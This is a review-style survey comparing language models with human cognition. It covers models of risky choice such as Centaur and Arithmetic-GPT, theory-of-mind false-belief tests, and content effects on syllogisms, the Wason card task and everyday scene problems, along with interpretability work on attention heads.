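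The choice of training numbers mattered here, since the curves were less human-like when the numbers were uniformly distributed. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the task alone can't explain the difference. The network plausibly learns to separate common numbers more finely than rare ones. If most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, telling 0.01 from 0.05 is more useful than telling 0.50 from 0.54. People may adapt to the numbers around them in the same way, which would make this a similarity in how people and models learn.

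But people decide which probabilities to talk about and how much to spend, so the frequencies of those numbers may already reflect the biases that the model is supposed to explain. Perhaps people talk mostly about near-certainties because they find intermediate probabilities hard to think about. The experiment therefore rules out copying from text about choices, but not a broader form of the shared-data explanation. Training the same network on frequencies from a natural process, such as rainfall, would help to show whether the biases depend on human data.

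Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people's departures from rational choice may be mostly errors of calculation. Their own model's results fit this idea poorly. On realistic sums, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 98%, so its distorted curves did not come from getting the sums wrong.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took almost the opposite approach. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, already trained on a vast amount of human text, and trained it further on choices people made in psychological experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in ordinary language and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They called the resulting model Centaur.

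Centaur learned from 90% of the participants and predicted the choices of the other 10%. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had one. It also predicted choices in some experiments outside its training data, such as a treasure hunt that replaced the spaceships it had trained on with flying carpets.

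Critics have questioned what Centaur bases its predictions on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in each person's earlier choices. Zhu also led the work on Arithmetic-GPT. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were most accurate with the original instructions, though, so the instructions did affect them.

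Oh and Gobet (2026) give the most detailed answer to this criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the input in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When placeholders such as "a shape" replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did worse than chance. Earlier choices alone were therefore not enough to predict behaviour in most experiments. However, a model that only lacked information could still perform at chance by picking at random, so results below chance suggest that the unfamiliar placeholders also misled the models. The predictions may therefore depend less on the content of the task than these results imply.

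Centaur may also not behave like a person when it makes its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. Halfway through, the better machine became the worse one. People usually switch after a few tries, but Centaur on average shifted only weakly toward the machine that was now better, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training behaved more like a typical learner, even though it was worse at predicting the next choice.

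The two teams also disagree about a slot-machine game in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people. The teams used different measures, so both results may be correct.

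Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. People can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, but Bowers (2025) found that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly. It could also respond accurately in a millisecond when asked to. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even if the model's results on such tests were human-like, they would not explain how people think.

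### Why good prediction need not mean a shared mechanism

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem using a very simple model that always repeats the previous choice. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once. The model will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if it makes its own choices, it will stay with the first machine forever. It predicts the person's choices well without representing rewards, which are why the person switched.

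Different methods can also reach the same accuracy. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) compared three ways of training a model to predict people's choices between gambles. In one, the model wrote out reasoning before each prediction, and in the other two it gave only the prediction. All three predicted people's choices about equally well, so accuracy alone could not show which, if any, worked the way people do.

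Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. In a related test, Binz and colleagues had used a game in which people found it hard to predict an artificial player. Centaur also struggled, predicting the artificial player with 35% accuracy, compared with 64% when it predicted human players. The trained model therefore has a human-like limit, but this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same training could have produced a different one.

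Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, and hopes that it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, including some of Centaur's creators, found evidence in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) that Centaur can also help produce theories. They had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between products, using only choices that Centaur had simulated. In ten experiments with real people, the best theory had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for a standard rule that chooses by the most reliable rating on which the products differ. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be wrong about much of human behaviour and still be useful if it is right where the competing theories disagree. Their task gave no feedback and its trials were independent, so it avoided the situations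 in which Centaur had behaved least like people.

Centaur's creators trained it to imitate human choices, so its resemblance to people is a clear case of shared data. Ordinary language models are more informative because nobody trained them specifically on these experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared many of them with people on Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. After pretraining alone, newer models matched people better than older ones did. Post-training consistently made the match worse, and the drop was larger in newer models. This fits the shared-data explanation.

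## Social inference: tests of what another person believes

People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they stand to gain, so predicting someone's behaviour often means working out what they have and haven't seen. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions theory of mind. Since 2023, leading language models have passed many of the standard tests for it, but their mistakes have often differed from people's.

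### The false-belief test

The best-known test measures whether someone understands that another person can be wrong. In a version from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John then comes home and wants to play with the cat, and the test-taker has to say where he will look for it.

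John will look for the cat in the basket. To see why, a solver has to track both where the cat is and where John last saw it. But a solver could also get the right answer by assuming that people in such stories are always wrong, so Kosinski added controls in which a small change to the story leaves John with a true belief.

| Version of the story | Where the cat is | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
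| Mark moves the cat while John is away | Box | Basket |
| John watches Mark move the cat | Box | Box |
| Mark moves the cat, then phones John to tell him | Box | Box |
| Mark plays with the cat and puts it back | Basket | Basket |

Another kind of false-belief test uses a misleading label. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and doesn't look inside. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

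Three-year-olds usually fail these tests and tend to answer that John will look in the box, where the cat really is. Most children begin to pass at around four or five. Adults still show some of the same bias towards the truth. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, in which adults predicted where a mistaken character would search. Those who knew where the object really was overestimated the probability that the character would look there.

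### How early models scored

Kosinski gave 11 models 40 newly written tasks, half about moved objects and half about misleading labels. Each task had the four kinds of story above, plus a reversed version of each that swapped the two places or the two foods. Each story came with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task, so a model that guessed between two answers to each question would solve about one task in 65,000.

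Small and old models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, solved 75%. That was about the average score of six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies, although those studies usually scored children less strictly. If a model had the same probability p of getting each answer right, and its errors were independent, it would solve this share of the tasks:

p^16

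A score of 75% then corresponds to answering 98% of individual questions correctly, and a score of 20% to answering 90% correctly. GPT-3.5 may therefore have done much better on individual questions than its overall score suggests.

The controls made a large difference for older models. A late version of GPT-3 solved 60% of the tasks without them and 20% with them, so it probably often treated characters as mistaken when they knew the truth. Kosinski cites research on a similar mistake, the true-belief error, in children aged four to six. Some pass the standard test but fail when the character has seen everything.

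### Small alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. The changes removed the character's reason for holding a false belief, but GPT-3.5 mostly continued the stories as if they were unaltered. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it to the box.

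The wording of the question also mattered. When the text about the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn", at 58%.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes, because a machine that had only memorised a times table would also get many multiplications right.

GPT-3.5's errors here were the opposite of young children's. Three-year-olds tend to answer that the character believes what is actually true, while GPT-3.5 tended to answer that the character holds the false belief such stories normally contain. The shared-data explanation fits both the model's success on the standard story and its failures, since its training text probably included many versions of this famous test, and these would usually end with the character being wrong.

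Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two tasks can't show how often a model fails, and suggested that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested possible causes by changing the story a little at a time. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. Some of the failures may therefore come from misunderstanding transparency more than from misunderstanding beliefs. This doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 got Mark's belief wrong.

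Ullman had assumed that people would cope with such changes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this by giving altered stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 757 people, each of whom read one story. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues suggest that both people and models may have stuck to a familiar script or overlooked physical details such as transparency. Readers may also assume that a writer who mentions a label wants them to use it.

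These results suggest that failing an altered test is weak evidence of lacking a theory of mind, since the 757 people presumably had one. They give less support to the idea that people and models share the same weaknesses, because the two groups may have failed on different alterations.

### Faux pas

In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues compared 250 people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on five kinds of test. People and all three models were nearly perfect on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 was better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories involving misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

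In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but it often answered that the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew. GPT-3.5 failed almost every item for the same reason. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, did better than people and scored 100% in all but one run.

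Strachan and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, and it got every item right. It could evidently make the inference but had not committed to it, which is a case of competence without performance.

LLaMA2-70B's high score turned out to be weak evidence that it could infer what the speaker knew. The team wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that the speaker didn't know, or neither. People and both GPT models changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered the stories that implied knowledge much as it answered the neutral ones, so it may have scored well on the original test because "didn't know" was always the correct answer.

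Even with the new question, GPT-4 was much more cautious than people. It gave uncertain answers for 47% of the neutral stories, compared with 9% for the 900 people who took this version. Strachan and colleagues suspect that training meant to stop the model from making unsupported claims caused this. If so, this is another case, like the choices in Psych-201, where post-training moved a model away from human behaviour.

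### Newer tests

Since then, researchers have made the stories harder or replaced them with games. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Sclar and colleagues. They used a program to generate stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects. On stories chosen to be difficult for models, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Because the stories were chosen for difficulty, these scores don't show how well the models would do on ordinary ones.

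Reasoning models give more robust answers on these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that they generally score higher than other models, with the largest gap on the benchmark that penalizes fragile answers most. The paper attributes most of the improvement to greater overall capability and part of it to reasoning.

Using another person's belief to choose an action can be harder than stating the belief. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) presents a new false-belief test in which a model has to work out what a speaker means, given the false belief, and then pick a suitable action. GPT-4 often picked an action without taking the belief into account.

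Games test this more directly because players have to act on their predictions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games. In one, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took into account how the player would react to its choices. To do well over 150 rounds, the player had to predict both the employer's next move and how the employer would respond to the player's own choices.

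| Player in the work-or-shirk game | Average points, ordinary prompt | Average points, told to predict the opponent first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 earned about as much as the 67 human players, and all the others earned less. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 did better than 184 people.

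Better scores didn't always come from better predictions. With the extra instruction, Gemini earned far more than before, even though its predictions of the employer's choices were worse than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from less repetitive play. The conditions also favoured the models, because their prompts contained the history of earlier choices, whereas people had to remember it and choose within three or four seconds.

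Other results cited by Sahin and colleagues are mixed. Street and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 reached adult level on questions about nested beliefs, such as what Alice believes Bob thinks. Lupu and colleagues (2026) tested models on Decrypto, a communication game in which players have to consider what teammates and opponents know. The models did worse than people, and even worse than simple programs that compare the meanings of words.

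### What language contributes

People write constantly about what others think, so a model could learn a lot about beliefs from text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of human behaviour this could explain. They used 192 short passages that earlier researchers had written for the purpose, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In each passage, someone moves an object while its owner is either present or absent. The last sentence stops just before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the".

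For each of 41 open models, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two locations:

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

A positive value means the model favours the original location, which is correct only if John missed the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. GPT-3 also scored about 74.5% in the original study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022).

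Trott and colleagues then tested whether the models' probabilities could fully account for people's answers. For all 41 models, adding whether John had seen the move improved the prediction of those answers, so people were using something that these models had not fully picked up from text.

One finding did fit the shared-data explanation well. Both people and models chose the original location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" when a claim is uncertain or false, and both people and models could learn this from language.

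The study can't show that text is insufficient in principle. Models scored about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the sample left out the leading commercial models. But many of the models tested had trained on far more language than any person encounters, so people need less of it to reach the same score.

Evidence from deaf people who learned a language late suggests that language matters for humans too. Kosinski cites a study by Pyers and Senghas (2009) of signers in Nicaragua, where deaf people had recently created a new sign language. Adults who had learned an early form of it as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they generally failed a false-belief test that relied very little on language. During the two years of the study, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs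 improved.

The study was small, but it separates social experience from language, which normally develop together. These adults had spent decades among other people, so social experience alone had apparently not been enough. Language could help by giving people words for beliefs, or by letting them discuss misunderstandings. The signers could connect each new sign to people they had watched and known, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn both the words and the situations from text.

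### How a model tracks an outdated belief

Sahin and colleagues searched two open models for the parts that produce false-belief answers. They focused on attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. They ran a model on two similar stories and copied one head's output from the first run into the second. If the answer changed as predicted, that head probably carried the relevant information.

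The main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had two largely separate groups of attention heads. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, registers whether a belief is out of date. The other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the old or the new location. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98.

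Many of the heads that register an outdated belief were also important in two tasks that don't involve beliefs. Sahin and colleagues wrote similar stories about photographs, which keep showing a food truck in its old place after it has moved, and short Python programs about lists. In Python, a copied list keeps its old contents when the original changes, much as John's belief does, while a second name for the same list shows the change. The pattern of effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

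The team also extracted the signal that distinguished outdated from current photographs and added it to these heads as the model read belief stories. This signal pushed the model towards the opposite answer slightly more strongly than the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other directions was weaker. For example, when the model read code, the belief signal had only 36% of the code signal's effect.

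The human brain seems to work differently. A region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs or maps, although some researchers question how specific it is to beliefs. Children may start with a more general ability. A 1990 paper by Zaitchik, the source of Sahin and colleagues' photograph task, reported that preschoolers struggle with both outdated photographs and false beliefs.

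This favours the shared-task explanation for success on the simplest stories. Any solver has to keep the old state of the world separate from the new one, and people and models may do this in different ways. But Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, and their stories had a regular structure. They could have missed parts of the networks that deal only with beliefs, and the models might still have solved the stories with an abstract template.

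### Does passing the tests show the ability?

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, doubts that learning patterns in language is a good way to reach human-like social understanding. Animals and young children can understand others' actions and goals without language. On this view, minds start out able to model the world, including the people in it, and language then extends that ability. A system that starts with language has to learn everything else indirectly, which could explain why models do very well on some tasks and fail at easier ones. Tenenbaum cites a 2025 study in which models that could process images struggled to match people's judgements about physics, causes and other people's minds.

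Tenenbaum's alternative is to have a language model translate a situation into a small program that represents what might be true and how likely it is, which is then run to draw inferences. In one experiment, people read the results of a series of team races and judged how strong each athlete was, or how hard they had tried. A prototype of this approach matched their judgements better than a language model did on its own. These results are preliminary, and much of the program's structure for judging people comes from what the language model learned from text.

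The Nicaraguan study is compatible with this view, but it suggests that the extension matters a great deal, since adults with ordinary social lives failed a basic test without it. GPT-5's success in games doesn't refute Tenenbaum either, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and so learned from rewards as well as from text.

Kosinski defends treating success on these tests as evidence of theory of mind, because we credit other people with it based on their behavior, and because simple tricks are unlikely to produce the right answers to a false-belief story, its controls and their reversed versions. Kosinski also uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that a machine only follows instructions. A tiny room replaces every neuron in a person's brain, and an operator in each room follows written rules that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. None of the operators would understand the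 person's thoughts, but Kosinski argues that the whole system would. This is a reply to the claim that no machine could have theory of mind, but it doesn't show whether a particular language model does.

Ullman argues that we can trust these tests for children and still doubt them for machines. We judge minds partly by what we know about how they produce their behaviour. If a motion detector triggers a recording of "have a nice day", nobody takes it as a sign of goodwill. Children also see far less text than models do, so they have had much less chance to learn the answers as patterns.

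By that standard, the work on attention heads matters more than another high score. A general method for tracking outdated information could still count as real competence, just as Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent at addition without adding as people do. But the method would need to work when several people hold different false beliefs. If Alice and Bob each missed a different move, the model would have to link each old location to the right person, as well as detect that something is out of date. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested stories like this.

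## Reasoning that depends on content: syllogisms, the card task and everyday scenes

An argument's validity depends only on its form. If all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks, and the argument stays valid if we replace dogs with lawyers and barking with singing. But people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, and so do many language models. This is a content effect, a change in accuracy caused by a problem's subject when its logical form stays the same.

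### How beliefs affect people's logic

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used premises like these:

- Nothing addictive is cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. The argument is valid, but the conclusion is hard to believe. The same premises don't prove that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That is true in real life, but the premises could also hold in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

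Evans and colleagues put arguments like these into short news-style passages. They told 24 students to assume that the passages were true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often the students said yes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. They still took some account of logic, since they accepted unbelievable conclusions much more often when the argument was valid.

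The premises used "no" and "some", and such statements mean the same when reversed, so earlier researchers' suggestion that people misread "all A are B" as "all B are A" can't explain these results. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two other explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

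*Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the same bias in 157 people. They were slower as well as less accurate when logic conflicted with belief, so people may notice a conflict even when they answer incorrectly.

### Wason's card task

In 1968, the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule?

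The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule. The 3 doesn't matter, since the rule allows other letters to have a 3. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Even when Wason explained that the rule didn't work in reverse, very few people got the puzzle right.

Now suppose the cards represent people in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the puzzle has the same form. But several studies found poor results with other familiar, plausible rules, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solve the abstract version less than half the time.

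### Where models matched people and where they did better

In their preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues gave both kinds of puzzle to people and to five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (a post-trained version of PaLM 2) and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The first 625 participants each answered one question of each type. Another 360 took part later, with a 50 pence bonus for solving the card task.

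In an easier first task, people and models answered questions such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?" Both were nearly always right, and whether the statements were believable had no significant effect on their accuracy.

People and all five models did better on syllogisms when the conclusion's believability matched its validity. Most of the bias came from accepting believable conclusions, valid or not, as in Evans and colleagues' experiment. The same individual syllogisms also tended to be difficult for people and models, even after the analysis controlled for problem type. Models were less confident on problems that people answered slowly.

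On the card task, by contrast, people did no better than chance overall. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guesser would be right one time in six. The bonus made no significant difference. Only the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only with realistic rules, such as one about passports for travellers leaving the US. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of them this advantage was only marginally significant. Two of the larger models beat chance even with arbitrary rules, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions.

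People and models both showed a content effect, but the errors behind it differed. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. Models did this less often, but were more likely to choose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of this difference, but not all of it, depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Larger models were usually more accurate, but their content effects weren't always smaller. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged syllogisms mainly by whether the conclusion was believable. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models relied more on logic, especially when the conclusion was unbelievable, so on this task the more capable models were closer to the human pattern. Flan-PaLM 2 behaved much like the version without post-training, which suggests that the bias arises in pretraining.

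Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models, like people, favour believable conclusions. Models may copy faulty arguments that people wrote, which is the shared-data explanation. Alternatively, the bias may help people in familiar situations, where believable conclusions are usually correct, and help models predict text, which is mostly about believable things. This is closer to the shared-task explanation. Training a small model on text that contains ordinary facts but no faulty arguments would help distinguish the two.

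### Errors that don't depend on belief

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) found only partial support for the prediction that larger models make more of the same mistakes as people. This would be expected if models simply copied people's faulty arguments, because larger models predict human text better. The researchers wrote syllogisms about unrelated groups, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that prior beliefs could not help or mislead. They tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on all 64 types of syllogism, using 30 sets of words, and compared the answers with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment.

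In 27 of the 64 types of syllogism, a conclusion follows from the premises. People got about 50% of these right and the best model about 75%. The two largest models both did better than people, though the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. Eisape and colleagues suggest that computer code in the training data may have taught the models to reason better than the people who wrote the text they learned from.

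But the models also made some of the same mistakes as people. Suppose that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. People overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, but people gave this answer only 3% of the time. PaLM 2 models had the same trouble, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to confident errors of this kind. All the syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people.

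The Llama 2 models had about the same average accuracy as people but failed some syllogisms that people find easy. One was "some A are B, all B are C", which implies that some A are C.

For the other 37 types, the correct answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give this answer, and PaLM 2 models almost never gave it. If these types were included, the best model would have scored only about 32% (0.75 × 27/64). The missing answers were partly due to the prompt, since Eisape and colleagues got the models to answer "nothing follows" by testing them in another way.

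### Reasoning models

Letting a model write out its steps can reduce content effects. Lampinen and colleagues found that it helped strong models with unfamiliar versions of the card task, particularly when the prompt included an example of the right reasoning. Some later models hardly show the effect on syllogisms at all. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models, including these:

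| Model | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models did better when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since the gap is larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one. Training a model to reason doesn't always remove the gap either, since Qwen3-Next Thinking is a reasoning model and has a gap of 28 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B have almost no gap, but they also get nearly everything right. People showed no content effect on the question about puddles but a large one on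 syllogisms, so these two models might also show one on harder problems.

Logic and belief seem to be partly separate inside language models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a circuit for syllogisms that suppresses the term the premises share and passes on information about the other terms. Other attention heads, which carry beliefs, can interfere with this circuit.

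Both papers come from a competition that penalises content effects:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

With this formula, a content effect of 1 cuts the score by 41%. The UFAL-CUNI system avoids most of the problem by translating each sentence into logical notation and using a theorem prover to check whether the argument is valid. Belief can't influence the theorem prover, although it could still affect the translation.

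### Soup, stoves and paintings

People rarely have to evaluate syllogisms in daily life, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short problems about everyday scenes. Each problem had a missing word or phrase and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

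The soup isn't on the stove, so the expected answer is that it gets colder, but only 31% of people chose it. When the soup was on the stove, 85% correctly said that it would get warmer. When the question was reversed and people were told that Ali had turned on the stove and the soup had got colder, 95% worked out that it had been on the table. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, made the same mistake as most people on the first question and also got this reversed question wrong.

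Another set of problems asked about compass directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and so is a painting that was north of Ali before the turn. But people answered 64% of the problems correctly when they involved distant places and 58% when they involved nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city makes people think of a map, where north is fixed, while a painting makes them think of a room, where they don't usually use compass directions.

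This difference is small and doesn't hold for every problem. For example, 65% of people were right about a box to the north of Ali, but 50% were right about Milwaukee. Only about 18 people answered each problem, so these figures are rough.

Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma 4 12B was less accurate, at 61%, but best matched people's pattern of success and failure. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between its scores and people's accuracy was 0.89. For 15 of the combinations, it matched individual people's answers about as well as other people did.

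The results of the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), predicted people's accuracy less well because these models avoided many of the mistakes that people made. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on problems that people often got wrong, so the same problems may have been hard for it even though it solved them. That possibility fits the shared-task explanation.

### Were people really making mistakes?

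To check whether people had done badly because they weren't paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group (70 people according to the results, 49 according to the methods) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People often gave the same wrong answer again and even wrote justifications for it. The odds of getting a question wrong the second time were 3.84 times higher if the person had got it wrong the first time. That comparison also requires repeating questions people first got right, but the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong.

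Repeated errors don't prove faulty reasoning, though, because people may consistently understand a question differently from its author. A reader might assume that the stove matters because the story mentions it, or that soup near a stove is about to be cooked. Some expected answers are also debatable. In one problem, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close to him, and the answer counted as correct is that it is still close to him. Only about 10% of people agreed. Models trained on human text would probably pick up the same assumptions about what a story implies.

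Some participants may also have used a language model to answer, which would make people and models look alike. The team collected the main data in January 2025 through the online platform Mechanical Turk. They found no cluster of people whose answers were unusually close to a model's, but a few participants may still have used a model.

### Finding the parts of a model that respond to content

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of the similarity inside the models. They sometimes call the parts they studied neurons, but these were attention heads, like the ones that Sahin and colleagues studied. For each model, they followed these steps:

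1. They wrote six altered versions of each problem. Three changed its structure and therefore the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". The other three changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a statue, which left the correct answer the same.
2. They ran the model on the original problem and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to the wrong one.
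3. They estimated how this preference would change if one head's output came from an altered version and everything else stayed the same.
4. They averaged these changes over all the problems, which gave each head one score for content and another for structure. The heads whose content score most exceeded their structure score counted as content-sensitive, and those with the opposite pattern as structure-sensitive.
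5. They switched off increasing numbers of content-sensitive heads by setting their output to zero, and measured how well the model's preferences still correlated with people's accuracy. They did the same with structure-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random.

They measured the preference as log odds, as Trott and colleagues did for the two locations of the book. The effect of a head in step 3 is then:

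effect of a head = original preference − preference with the replaced output

Suppose the preference is 3 on the original problem. If replacing one head's output with its output for the statue lowers the preference to 1, but replacing it with its output for "south" lowers the preference only to 2.9, the head responds mainly to content.

Switching off content-sensitive attention heads quickly reduced Gemma 4 12B's agreement with people. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did. In a statistical model of these results, the correlation with people was about 0.20 lower without content-sensitive heads than without structure-sensitive heads. Across 15 language models, the difference was about 0.14. The activity of content-sensitive heads also predicted people's accuracy on new problems better than the activity of structure-sensitive heads did.

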